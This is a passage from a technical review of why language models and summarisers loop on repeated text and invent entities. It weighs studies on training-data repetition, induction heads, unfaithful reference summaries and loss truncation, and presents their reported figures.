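Call the table without its last column $B$. Squaring $B$ gives the probability of getting from any word to any other in two steps. The chance of being back at the same word after two steps is 0.8 for "the", 0.48 for "court" and 0.32 for "mill", which add up to 1.6. Fu and colleagues define the average repetition probability as

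$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, $n$ is the number of words and $\zeta$ is the share of entries in $B$ that are above zero. The average number of words that can follow a word is $\zeta n$, which is 4/3 in this table, so the first term is 1.6 ÷ (4/3) = 1.2. Each later term is 0.6 times the one before, so the sum is 1.2 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 3.

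$R$ is a score rather than a probability, since it can equal 3. It also overcounts, because $B^{2k}$ includes every way of returning to the starting word after $2k$ steps, even "the court the mill the", which never repeats the same loop. Fu and colleagues accepted the larger quantity because it is easier to sum.

They attribute repetition mainly to high-inflow words, which many other words predict strongly. The inflow of "the" is the sum of its column, 1.6. If "court" and "mill" instead each lead to "the" with probability 0.4 and to each other with probability 0.4, the end marker keeps its probability of 0.2, but the inflow of "the" halves. $R$ drops to 0.8, partly because words now have two possible successors on average. Greedy decoding has the opposite effect because it keeps only the most probable successor, so "the" always leads to "court" and "court" always leads to "the". Every term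 of the series is then 2, and $R$ is infinite.

To reduce inflow, Fu and colleagues merged strongly linked pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens before training. In a language model that used nucleus sampling, merging lowered the share of repeated n-grams from 0.195 to 0.156. In one sample from the paper, the model with merging still writes almost the same sentence about a battalion four times, changing little besides the month.

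They also tested a sequence-to-sequence model that translates between English and German. With greedy decoding, its repeated share was only 0.033, compared with 0.733 for the language model. Translated sentences are short, which leaves less room to loop, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that summaries loop as often as open-ended generation.

Xu and colleagues object that a Markov model takes too little of the preceding text into account. In the table above, the chance of repeating the loop is the same after one repetition as after fifty, whereas in real models it rises. Fu and colleagues proved that $R$ changes little if a real network departs from the Markov model by small random amounts that average zero, but self-reinforcement steadily raises the probability of a repeated word, so the proof does not cover it. The theory can explain why some words lead back to themselves, but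 not why a model becomes trapped in a loop.

### Training on more and less repetitive text

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested how training text affects real networks. They used Wikitext-103, web pages, legal documents and two sets of scientific papers. They sorted the texts in each of these five collections by rep-2, cut the sorted list into six shards with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 from scratch on each shard. They evaluated all the models from one collection on the same test set, using greedy decoding. Within each collection, models trained on more repetitive shards produced more repetitive text.

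The models also amplified the repetition they had learned more than tenfold. This result both supports the view and poses a problem for it. Imitation alone would produce about as much repetition as the training text contains, so something else must increase it. Greedy decoding and self-reinforcement are the obvious candidates.

Another weakness of sorting is that it may change more than the amount of repetition. The most repetitive sixth of an encyclopedia probably contains more lists, statistics and formulaic entries than the rest. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on complete datasets, using a method they call repetition dropout.

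Take the training text "The court met on Tuesday . The court heard two lawyers ." The bigram "The court" occurs twice. With a probability of 0.6, repetition dropout hides both occurrences from the attention mechanism, so the network has to predict the other words without looking at them. Each layer makes its own random choice, and the hiding stops once training is over. As a control, Li and colleagues hid an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives rep-2 as a percentage:

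| Training text | Human text | Ordinary training | Random dropout | Repetition dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 3.56 | 47.05 | 38.33 | 9.78 |
| FreeLaw (legal documents) | 2.77 | 51.74 | 38.82 | 10.15 |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 4.53 | 73.96 | 63.43 | 25.24 |

Repetition dropout reduced repetition far more than the control did on all three datasets. Fine-tuning a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters using repetition dropout gave a rep-2 of 11.36%, compared with 54.26% after ordinary fine-tuning.

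Repetition in the training text predicts loops well within one kind of writing but less well across kinds. Human legal text is the least repetitive of the three kinds in the table, yet the model trained on it repeated itself more than the model trained on Wikitext-103.

Repetition dropout also made the model worse at predicting human text, raising perplexity on Wikitext-103 from 21.98 to 28.26. Random dropout raised it only to 23.50. The generated text became much less repetitive but not much more like human writing overall, with MAUVE rising only from 0.50 to 0.52.

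To find the reason, Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated bigrams from Wikitext-103. Almost half were grammatical, such as "of the". About a quarter were set expressions like "pair of", and another quarter related to the article's subject. When they hid the earlier occurrence from an ordinary GPT-2, the probability of the subject words fell noticeably, but the other two kinds were unaffected. Models evidently use earlier occurrences mainly to predict names and topic words. A summariser needs this ability to keep a name such as "Okafor" the same each time it appears.

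Li and colleagues describe repetition dropout as a way to regulate the amount of repetition in the training data. This description favors their view more than the method warrants, because the repeated words stay in the text and the model must still learn to predict them, but it can't do so by copying. The experiment therefore shows that learning to copy from repeated text is a major cause of loops. This finding is also compatible with the view that copying circuits in the network are to blame.

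### Whether the rival explanations reduce to this one

Li and colleagues also argue that earlier remedies worked because each penalised repetition in the data in its own way. They tested this on two methods, ScaleGrad and the merging of high-inflow pairs.

Lin, Han and Joty (2021), in *Straight to the Gradient*, introduced ScaleGrad, a change to training that favours words not yet used in the text. At each step it multiplies the probability of every new word by a factor $\gamma$ below one, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one:

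$$\tilde p_i=\frac{\gamma p_i}{\gamma P_{\text{new}}+P_{\text{used}}}\ \text{ for new words},\qquad \tilde p_i=\frac{p_i}{\gamma P_{\text{new}}+P_{\text{used}}}\ \text{ for used ones}$$

$P_{\text{new}}$ and $P_{\text{used}}$ are the total probabilities of new words and of words already used. Suppose the correct next word is new and has probability 0.5, and words already used share the other 0.5. With $\gamma$ at 0.2, the training loss uses 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 0.17, as the correct word's probability. The model has to raise the real probability to 0.83 before the adjusted one reaches 0.5. Since the adjustment applies only in training, the finished model tends to favour new words.

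In Lin and colleagues' own tests, ScaleGrad reduced the rep-2 of a fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikitext-103 from 50.0% to 21.5%. It also reduced rep-2 from 0.59 to 0.27 in a model that writes paragraphs describing images, so having a source to describe does not by itself prevent heavy repetition. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, ScaleGrad raised ROUGE-1 from 41.87 to 42.19, but this gain cannot come from fewer long loops because the summariser, like BART in the DITTO test, already used trigram blocking.

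Li and colleagues applied both methods to different sets of words in Wikitext-103. If loops are learned from repetition, applying the methods only to repeated words should work nearly as well as applying them to every word, and better than applying them to a random set of the same size.

| Treatment | Share of words treated | rep-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 47.05% |
| Merge all high-inflow pairs | 31.1% | 41.91% |
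| Merge only those that repeat | 8.1% | 43.62% |
| Merge the same number at random | 8.1% | 52.41% |
| ScaleGrad on all earlier words | 100% | 12.49% |
| ScaleGrad on repeated words | 19.0% | 17.53% |
| ScaleGrad on a random subset | 19.0% | 22.97% |

The merging results fit the prediction, although merging did little in any version. The ScaleGrad results are much less favourable than Li and colleagues suggest. Full ScaleGrad removed 35 points, treating the repeated words removed 30, and treating a random subset removed 24, yet they call the random subset ineffective compared with the other two versions. A random subset will include some repeated words by chance, which might account for part of its success, but most of the benefit seems to come from encouraging new words in general.

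Li and colleagues dispute the view that the likelihood loss causes loops, since their own model used the same loss and repeated itself far less. This is a fair argument that the loss alone is not sufficient. They also regard self-reinforcement as a by-product of learning from repetitive text. In human writing, the second mention of a topic word is usually easier to predict than the first, so a model can reduce its loss by learning that repeats become more likely. They support their claim that repetition dropout breaks the self-reinforcing cycle with sample outputs, without the kind of measurement that Xu and colleagues made.

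The argument leaves out decoding. All the main comparisons use greedy decoding, and Holtzman and colleagues had already eliminated nearly all loops by changing only the decoding method. Repetition in the training text may give a model a tendency to loop, but the decoding method largely determines whether loops appear in the output.

### Two results that need care

DITTO, the training method aimed at self-reinforcement, halved the share of duplicate 4-grams in Xu and colleagues' tests, but in Li and colleagues' replication the share fell only from 32.6% to 28.3%. Taken at face value, the weaker result would count against self-reinforcement as a major cause of repetition.

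Xu and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on samples of up to 1,536 tokens and had it continue 50-token openings for 100 tokens. Li and colleagues used a 12-layer model, samples of up to 256 tokens, 32-token openings and 128-token continuations. Since DITTO fills a training sample with copies of one sentence, a 25-token sentence would appear about 60 times in the longer sample and 10 times in the shorter one. Having fewer copies might make the training less effective, though neither paper tests this. Li and colleagues also list their settings for three of the earlier methods but not for DITTO, and they do not report duplicate sentences, which DITTO is designed to reduce. Their replication is a reason to doubt that DITTO works everywhere, but it leaves the question of self-reinforcement largely open.

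Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023. Without fine-tuning, its continuations had a rep-2 of 47.79%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, reduced this to 15.08%. Fine-tuning on 50,000 Wikitext-103 passages rewritten as instructions raised it to 54.10%, and a mixture of the two gave 41.63%. The three fine-tuned models rank in the same order as their training sets, whose own rep-2 was 5.54% for Alpaca, 9.67% for the mixture and 10.31% for the Wikitext passages.

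This is weaker support than it looks, because Alpaca and Wikitext differ in much more than repetition. Alpaca consists of answers to requests, while Wikitext is encyclopedia prose. If Alpaca's answers are shorter, they would have a lower rep-2 for that reason alone, and training on them would also make the model stop sooner. The increase after Wikitext training also did not extend to longer runs of words, since the share of repeated 4-grams fell slightly, from 38.5% to 36.8%.

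Larger models also repeated themselves less, up to a point. In the OPT family, rep-2 dropped sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off. The 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

### Stock phrases in summaries

The best evidence on BART, T5 and PEGASUS comes from Salkar and colleagues' study of self-repetition. They fine-tuned each model on five datasets and tested each fine-tuned version on all five, giving 75 combinations of model, training set and test set. Their statistical analysis covered 731,406 summaries, including the human-written references.

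The table gives the repetition score, the share of summaries that have a run of four or more words in common with another summary, when the training and test data came from the same dataset:

| Dataset | BART | PEGASUS | T5 | Human writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| XSum | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Medical trials | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Scientific papers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
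| Reddit posts | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Human writers already used stock phrases in summaries of news and medical trials, and the models exaggerated this habit. The models did not exaggerate it on Reddit, where human summaries take nearly all their word pairs from the post, so a model trained on them learns to copy from the source and relies less on stock phrases.

BART scored high on CNN/DailyMail partly because its summaries were long, averaging 103 words compared with 52 for the human ones. Salkar and colleagues checked this with a regression that predicts each summary's logarithmic score from its length, the model and the datasets. After controlling for length, BART still added 1.79 to the score relative to human writers, while T5 and PEGASUS added close to zero. Limiting BART's output to 50 tokens reduced its effect only to 1.60.

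The choice of training set had an effect of similar size. Compared with training on CNN/DailyMail, training on medical trials added 2.28 and training on scientific papers added 1.43. The human summaries in both datasets are very formulaic, which fits the idea that repetition in the data leads to repetition in the output. But the three models were fine-tuned on the same data and still differed greatly, so BART's excess must come from its design or its pretraining, which the regression cannot separate.

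Some of the clearest cases appeared when a summariser was given unfamiliar material. After training on scientific papers, BART wrote "this paper reports the results of an investigation" in 143 of 11,490 news summaries, including one about a man accused of killing a schoolgirl in Calais. The phrase occurs in only two of the 203,037 papers in the training set, although parts of it are more common.

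It is less certain whether unfamiliar material increases self-repetition in general. Salkar and colleagues found that accounting for the pairing of training and test set improved the regression's predictions, with a p-value far below 0.001. But with so many summaries, even small effects pass such a test, and some pairings increased repetition while others reduced it. Models trained on medical trials repeated themselves more than the separate effects of training and test set would predict, both when tested on scientific papers and when tested on medical trials. Models trained on scientific papers and tested on medical trials repeated themselves less than those effects would predict.

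Some stock phrases include the names of people who aren't in the source text. After training on XSum, BART introduced 16 CNN/DailyMail summaries as part of a "series of letters" by the columnist Farai Sevenzo, whose name appears nowhere in that dataset. PEGASUS made similar errors with Reddit posts. It summarized a post about having to take business writing classes for a finance degree as Ahmedou Ould-Abdallah looking back on his time at the University of Cape Town.

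These phrases are not always copied from the fine-tuning data. The full Farai Sevenzo phrase does not occur in XSum's training set, though shorter parts of it may. PEGASUS fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail added "click here for all the latest transfer news" to 73 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, but the phrase occurs in neither the training set nor the test set. Salkar and colleagues suggest that such text may come from pretraining. PEGASUS's pretraining text came from web pages and news sites, where such an advertisement would fit. If the phrases do come from pretraining, cleaning the fine-tuning data would remove only some of them.

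### Repetition within a text and repetition of whole texts

"Repetition in the training data" can mean that a phrase recurs within one text or that a whole document appears many times in the collection. The two have opposite effects on induction heads, the attention heads that copy whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared.

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on samples of web text that differed in how many passages contained a repeated bigram. They kept passage length and batch size constant. Induction heads were stronger when more passages contained a repeat, and none formed when only 30% did.

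They then trained 60 models on artificial text built from real word-pair statistics, to vary two quantities separately. Frequency is how often a word reappears in the same passage, and reliability is how often the word that followed it before follows it again. If a passage contains "Judge Okafor", a second "Judge" counts towards frequency, and a second "Okafor" right after it counts towards reliability. With a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed once reliability reached 0.3. With a reliability of only 0.1, they never formed at any frequency, so frequent repetition of individual words was not enough for the models to learn to copy.

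Repeating whole documents in the training data has a different effect. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on 100 billion mostly unique tokens, with a small set of documents repeated many times. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that repeats made up a tenth of the training tokens, a model with 800 million parameters performed like one with about 340 million.

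They explain this with some rough arithmetic. A model of that size has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one half as large has a loss of about 2.2. Memorising the repeated tenth of the data brings the loss on it to zero. If memorising uses up half the model's capacity, the average loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, which is slightly better than 2.0. Training therefore favours memorising, even though the model becomes worse on the rest of the data.

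Repeated training data harmed copying most. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by measuring how well models predicted the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* when it was repeated 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training data was repeated the most harmful number of times, models copied only as well as models a third of their size, though their overall loss was equivalent to a reduction in size of at most 15%. Their induction heads were also weaker. In the worst-affected two-layer models, loss did not fall at all with further copies of the paragraph, so self-reinforcement had disappeared.

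This evidence suggests that repeated phrases within a text lead a model to form the circuit that sustains loops, and that duplicated documents can damage that circuit. Neither team measured loops in generated text, so the link between the circuit and loops is an inference, though a plausible one. If it is right, the dispute over whether loops come from the training data or the network seems partly mistaken, because Aoyama and colleagues describe how a property of the data produces a circuit that can then copy phrases that never appeared in training.

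In the network explanation, the balance between components still matters once the circuit exists. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes a theory of "induction head toxicity", in which loops arise when induction heads dominate the output and leave the other attention heads little influence. Two networks trained on the same text could both learn to copy but differ in that balance.

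### Same corpus, different networks

Vera Zúñiga's census of 17 pretrained models suggests that models trained on the same corpus may differ in how often they loop. In one test, each model saw only the last two tokens. Four Pythia models with between 70 million and 1 billion parameters ended up repeating one token forever from between 37% and 80% of the starting points. Three GPT-Neo models, trained on the same corpus and with between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, did so from at most 5%.

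The two families have similar endpoints, and the newline character was the most common one for six of these seven models. GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters reached the newline, its most common endpoint, from 54% of the starting points, but never stayed there. Vera Zúñiga proposes that the corpus determines which token a model drifts towards, and that something in the network determines whether that token leads back to itself.

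The census also counts against the high-inflow theory of Fu and colleagues, who specifically blamed inflow rather than frequency. In 12 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison, the most common endpoint was among the top tenth of words by inflow, but common words tend to have high inflow simply because they are common. When Vera Zúñiga compared each endpoint with 50 words of similar frequency, the endpoint had higher inflow than its typical peer in only one model. This agrees with the weak results that Li and colleagues got from merging high-inflow pairs.

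One comparison in the census changes almost nothing but the training data. The Pythia suite includes a second set of models trained on a version of the corpus with near-duplicate documents removed. At 410 million parameters, the model trained on the original corpus ended up repeating a single token from 46% of the starting points, and the model trained on the deduplicated corpus did so from 43%. But the deduplicated corpus was smaller, so the second model went through it about one and a half times and saw much of the text twice. The comparison also concerns duplicated documents, whereas Li and colleagues studied repetition within texts.

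Vera Zúñiga acknowledges several limits of the census. It is observational, so it cannot refute an experiment that changes the training data. Pythia and GPT-Neo may differ in tokeniser, optimiser, training schedule and data order, and any of these could be responsible. Most importantly, the census does not measure generated text. Nobody has established that a model that gets stuck on a newline after two random tokens is also more likely to loop when it continues a real passage, let alone when it summarises an article.

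### An experiment to separate data from network

A decisive experiment would vary both model design and the amount of repetition within training texts. Researchers could train the Pythia and GPT-Neo designs from scratch with the same tokeniser, optimiser and data order, using several random seeds for each. They would train each design on several versions of one corpus that differ in how often phrases recur within a text but match in length, subject and word frequency. Aoyama and colleagues' method for selecting passages would be a good starting point. The number of duplicated documents would have to stay constant, because duplicating documents has the opposite effect on copying from repeating phrases within a text.

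The researchers would then measure rep-n in real continuations under greedy decoding. If repetition varied with the corpus and the two designs behaved alike, the data explanation would be right. A consistent difference between the designs on the same corpus would show that the network matters independently. Repeating the experiment with the induction heads switched off would test whether the data acts through them. If more repetitive training text no longer led to more loops, the two explanations would describe successive steps of one process.

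Summarisers would need their own version of the experiment because they learn from both pretraining text and reference summaries. It would vary repetition in each separately, use beam search without trigram blocking, and compare the loops with the repetition in the references. CNN/DailyMail would suit this better than XSum because its summaries are longer.

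## The view that invented entities are learned from unfaithful reference summaries

Training text may also explain the other failure, invented entities, because many reference summaries contain details that their articles lack. The likelihood loss rewards a model for predicting every word of a reference, including those details. The model therefore learns to add similar details to its own summaries, and it has to guess them because they aren't in the article.

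If this view is right, a model should invent fewer entities when researchers clean its references or make training ignore the unsupported parts. Several teams tried both approaches between 2020 and 2024.

### Details that the articles lack

Maynez and colleagues supply most of the evidence that references are unfaithful. They randomly sampled 500 articles from XSum's test set and collected five summaries of each, consisting of the reference and four system outputs. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs. They marked every span that the article did not support and classed it as intrinsic (the article's own material, wrongly combined) or extrinsic (added from outside). A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked the same word.

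| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful, or at least true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with a copying mechanism | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| Transformer, pretrained | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| BBC journalists (the references) | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | – |

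77% of the references contain something the article does not support. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.71 on the references (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

The systems added outside material about as often as the journalists did, as the view predicts, but the great majority of the systems' additions were wrong. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. A model has learned only that summaries tend to give a judge's first name, whereas a reporter who writes "Judge Grace Okafor" knows what the name is.

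Pretraining improved faithfulness even though the references were the same. The two Transformers in the table have similar architectures, but one began fine-tuning from random weights and the other from BERT, a pretrained language model. The pretrained model hallucinated in 73% of its summaries, compared with 79% for the other, and more of its additions were true. The references therefore cannot be the whole explanation for hallucination, but because the drop was only six points, they could still account for much of it.

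XSum has this problem because each reference is the article's opening sentence, and the rest of the article may not repeat the facts given there. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) includes an article about two buses that burned outside a Holiday Inn in Hope Street. Only the reference mentions Belfast. Another article refers to West Bromwich Albion's new director of football as "the 48-year-old former Arsenal goalkeeper". A fine-tuned BART model generated the name Steve Evans for him, which the article does not support.

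Nan and colleagues found that XSum's reference summaries average 2.08 named entities, of which 1.64 appear in the article, an entity precision of 79.0%. For CNN/DailyMail, the precision is 96.5%. Editors wrote that dataset's reference summaries as bullet points to accompany the articles, which the dataset keeps in full.

CNN/DailyMail fares worse in other checks. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) describes a filter based on automatic consistency scores that kept only 53.5% of CNN/DailyMail's training pairs and 58.0% of XSum's. CNN/DailyMail's summaries are longer, which may give each one more chances to fail the filter. The percentages also depend on the filter's threshold, so they are poor estimates of how many references are unfaithful.

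Unfaithful reference summaries also occur in languages other than English. *mFACE* (2022) used a model to predict whether each article in a 45-language news dataset entails its reference summary. The share of summaries predicted to be entailed ranged from 69% in Japanese to 28% in Punjabi, and it was below half in all but three languages.

### How a model learns to add details

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, explain that the likelihood loss is so sensitive to bad references because it has no upper limit. If a model gave even one reference a probability of zero, its total loss would be infinite, so it must assign some probability to every kind of reference, including those with facts that can't be inferred from the source document.

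Of 300 headlines classified by hand from Gigaword, a dataset used to train models to write news headlines, 35% required facts that weren't in the source text. One said that Microsoft was releasing software on "Thursday", though the text gave no day. A model that learns to add "Thursday" there will also be likely to add days to headlines for other stories.

A model can learn to give added details a high combined probability and still not write one. Suppose an article mentions only "Judge Okafor", and four in five reference summaries of such articles add a first name. After "Judge", a well-trained model then gives first names a combined probability of 0.8 and "Okafor" 0.2. If the model cannot predict which first name is right, each one might get no more than 0.05, so greedy decoding writes "Okafor". The model is more likely to invent a detail once it has written a phrase that only an invented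 detail can complete. After "The evidence is current to", almost every plausible continuation is a date, so the model writes the most likely date even if its probability is tiny.

Flores and Cohan found this phrase in Cochrane, a dataset of 4,459 medical abstracts with summaries written by experts. Many of these reference summaries give the date of the evidence when the abstract does not. For one review in the test set, one fine-tuned model generated the date February 2019, another generated September 2016, and a third generated both March and May 2017.

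Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, studied when models learn such additions. They fine-tuned BART and PEGASUS on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and a set of radio interviews, and examined each model at ten checkpoints saved during training. At each checkpoint, they generated summaries of 800 articles and recorded the probability the model gave to each word of the references. They counted errors with an automatic detector from Goyal and Durrett's (2021) *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*.

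Both models copied heavily at first. On XSum, BART reached the references' level of rewording after about 10% of training and PEGASUS after about 30%, and the level then stayed roughly constant. Factual errors on XSum gradually increased with training, although Goyal and colleagues had expected them to decline. Because rewording had levelled off, it cannot explain the extra errors. Over the same period, BART's ROUGE-1 rose from 41.9 to 44.7. Researchers who choose the checkpoint with the best ROUGE, as is common, may therefore choose one that produces more invented content.

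Supported words in the references became probable early in training, while unsupported words became probable later and remained less probable. In a story about a bomb hoax in Belfast, for example, BART soon learned to predict the supported word "package" but was slow to learn the unsupported "Party". Goyal and colleagues illustrate the pattern with only this summary and give no averages, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the rising error rate. Kang and Hashimoto's headlines show the same tendency, as those that required new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest.

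### Removing unsupported references

The most direct test is to remove unsupported references and retrain the model. Nan and colleagues ran a named-entity recognizer over every reference and deleted any sentence containing a name with no match in the article. If no sentences remained, they deleted the article-summary pair. In XSum, where each reference is a single sentence, this removed 34% of the training pairs and left 135,155. In CNN/DailyMail, it removed about 0.1% of the pairs and shortened some of the remaining references.

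They fine-tuned BART on the original and the filtered data, five times each:

| | XSum, original | XSum, filtered | CNN/DailyMail, original | CNN/DailyMail, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity precision | 93.6% | 98.2% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Share of the reference's entities recovered | 80.3% | 79.6% | 75.4% | 74.9% |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.6 | 45.4 | 43.7 | 43.4 |
| ROUGE-2 | 22.5 | 22.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 |

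On XSum, the share of unsupported entities fell from 6.4% to 1.8%, while ROUGE-1 fell by 0.2 points. This is the best evidence that unfaithful references cause invented entities. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) also reports higher entity precision on filtered datasets, with the largest gains on XSum and on scientific papers, whose references had contained the most unsupported entities.

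The test was easier than it looks because Nan and colleagues also filtered the test set, removing a third of XSum's test articles. The remaining articles contain the names used in their reference summaries. Few articles that omit their main character's name can have survived the filter, and those are the most likely to lead a model to invent one. Nan and colleagues filtered the test set so that no invented entity in a reference could count as correct, but entity precision compares the output only with the article, so they could have measured it on every test article. The check also ignored dates and numbers.

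Removing names can also make a summary less useful. For an article about a footballer, BART trained on the original data began its summary with "Wales midfielder Becky Lawrence". When trained on the filtered data, it wrote a first-person sentence about heading home to Wales that didn't identify the speaker.

Losing examples to filtering matters more for small datasets. The entailment filter in *mFACE* reduced the Scottish Gaelic training set from 1,313 pairs to 557.

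### Loss truncation

Filtering needs a tool that recognises unsupported content. Kang and Hashimoto proposed to use the model's own loss instead, on the assumption that references with new facts are the hardest to predict. Their method, loss truncation, has three steps:

1. Train the model normally for a while, so that its losses become informative and it learns fluent wording from all the data.
2. Keep a record of the loss on the last 10,000 examples, and find the cutoff that separates the highest fraction $c$ from the rest.
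3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for any example above the cutoff, so that the model learns nothing from it.

They justify this with total variation distance, which measures how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's text from human text. It runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (always), so a few bad references can raise it only a little. It is hard to minimise directly, but the likelihood loss puts a ceiling on it. If $p$ is the distribution of human references, $\hat p$ the model's distribution and $p_t$ what remains of $p$ after removing a fraction $c$, then

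$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat p,p)^2\le\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\hat p)+2c+c^2$$

KL is the part of the likelihood loss that a better model could remove. Suppose a model reproduces 90% of human references perfectly and gives the other 10% a probability of zero. The true distance is 0.1. Without truncation, KL is infinite, so the upper bound on the distance is useless. With $c$ at 0.1, KL is zero and the bound is the square root of 0.21, or about 0.46. This bound is still loose, but a model can approach it without learning to invent entities.

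Kang and Hashimoto tested the method on Gigaword with $c$ set to 0.6. Only about 35% of the headlines required new facts, so the rule must also have discarded many good ones. Crowdworkers rated how much of each headline's content appeared in the article. Loss truncation averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines.

This score is limited evidence about pretrained summarisers because the model was an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, without pretraining. The headlines also came from a second procedure that generates many candidates and picks at random from the most probable tenth. The ratings do not cover that procedure with an ordinarily trained model, so it is unclear how much truncation contributed. The combination also produced less varied headlines, scoring 0.12 on a diversity measure, compared with 0.18 for beam search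 and 0.88 for plain sampling from the truncated model.

With pretrained models the results are weaker. Goyal and colleagues applied truncation to whole summaries when fine-tuning BART on XSum and found no improvement in factuality over ordinary training. Flores and Cohan tested it on five datasets, two for summarisation and three for text simplification. They counted the share of outputs with at least one unsupported entity, including dates and numbers. The table gives their results for both summarisation datasets and for Cochrane, which they class as simplification:

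| Training method | Cochrane | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.3% | 68.1% | 76.9% |
| Loss truncation | 42.7% | 58.8% | 72.6% |
| Loss truncation based on entities only | 20.6% | 61.3% | 75.5% |
| Unsupported sentences removed | 42.1% | 32.0% | 70.0% |
| Pairs with unsupported entities removed | 37.1% | 66.7% | 69.3% |

Loss truncation helped on all three datasets, but on XSum nearly three quarters of the outputs still contained an unsupported entity. Flores and Cohan traced the failure to the method's assumption that references with unsupported entities have higher losses. Before fine-tuning, references with and without unsupported entities had almost the same average loss. After one pass through the data, the averages on XSum were 0.049 and 0.043, and the two distributions overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them.

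### Ignoring single words

Goyal and colleagues estimate that a 20-word XSum reference has three or four errors, and averaging the loss over the whole summary hides their high losses. They therefore truncated the loss token by token. They trained BART normally for 5,000 steps, then for another 5,000 steps in which they left out of the loss any token whose loss was above the median of the last 10,000 tokens.

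One reference summary reports a new contract for the rugby player Jack Lam, but the article gives only his surname. The second phase of training excluded "Jack", "Championship", "until" and "2018", none of which the article supports. It still included "year" in "two-year", because that word is easy to predict once the model is given "two" from the reference. This method produced fewer factual errors than ordinary training, with about the same ROUGE and amount of rewording. However, the rule is wasteful because it discards half of all tokens to catch the 15–20% that are wrong, so most of the discarded tokens must be supported.

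Flores and Cohan tried a compromise that drops examples based only on the loss on their entity tokens. On Cochrane, this reduced the share of outputs with unsupported entities from 42.7% to 20.6%, but ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference summaries, fell from 37.6 to 21.8. On XSum and CNN/DailyMail, the method did worse than ordinary loss truncation.

The losses on XSum help explain this. After one pass, unsupported entities had an average loss of 0.95 and supported ones 1.35, so the unsupported ones were easier to predict. This seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues, but the two teams started from different models. Goyal and colleagues started with BART before any fine-tuning on summaries, while Flores and Cohan started with a BART already fine-tuned on XSum, which had seen these references. If models learn unsupported entities late, truncation can catch them only while their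 loss is still high.

The starting model also weakens the results for filtering in Flores and Cohan's table. After they cleaned the XSum references, about 70% of outputs still contained unsupported entities, whereas Nan and colleagues' 98.2% precision would imply about 4% of summaries, assuming two entities in each. The teams counted different entities on different test articles, but a model that has already learned to add details may also keep adding them after one pass through clean data. Flores and Cohan's CNN/DailyMail model had the same earlier training on XSum. When they applied loss truncation to Flan-T5, a later version of T5, only 25.7% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries had an unsupported entity, though the models also differ in other ways.

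Removing sentences from CNN/DailyMail references worked far better than removing whole pairs. The view does not predict this difference, since both methods are meant to leave no unsupported entities. Removing sentences also shortens the references, and a model that writes shorter summaries has fewer chances to make an error in each one. Each figure comes from a single run, and the entity check seems unreliable. It flagged 74 of 100 CNN/DailyMail references in one sample, yet removing every flagged pair cut the training set by only 35%.

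High loss is an imperfect sign of a bad reference. *Guarding Text Generation Models against Data Noise with Error Norm Truncation* (2023) points out that a word can have a low probability because many words would fit. Its method, Error Norm Truncation, therefore also considers how the model distributes probability over the other words. If the model gives the reference word "Leeds" a probability of 0.1 and dozens of towns share the rest, the model is only uncertain. The reference is more likely to be wrong if "York" has the other 0.9. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) describes a gentler form of truncation that gives improbable examples less weight instead of none.

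Goyal and Durrett use a detector to predict whether the article supports each grammatical link between two words of a reference summary, such as a verb and its subject. Training then ignores the words in unsupported links instead of discarding the whole example. They report that this produces more factual XSum summaries, but the detector needs human annotations of where the errors are.

### The cost in copying

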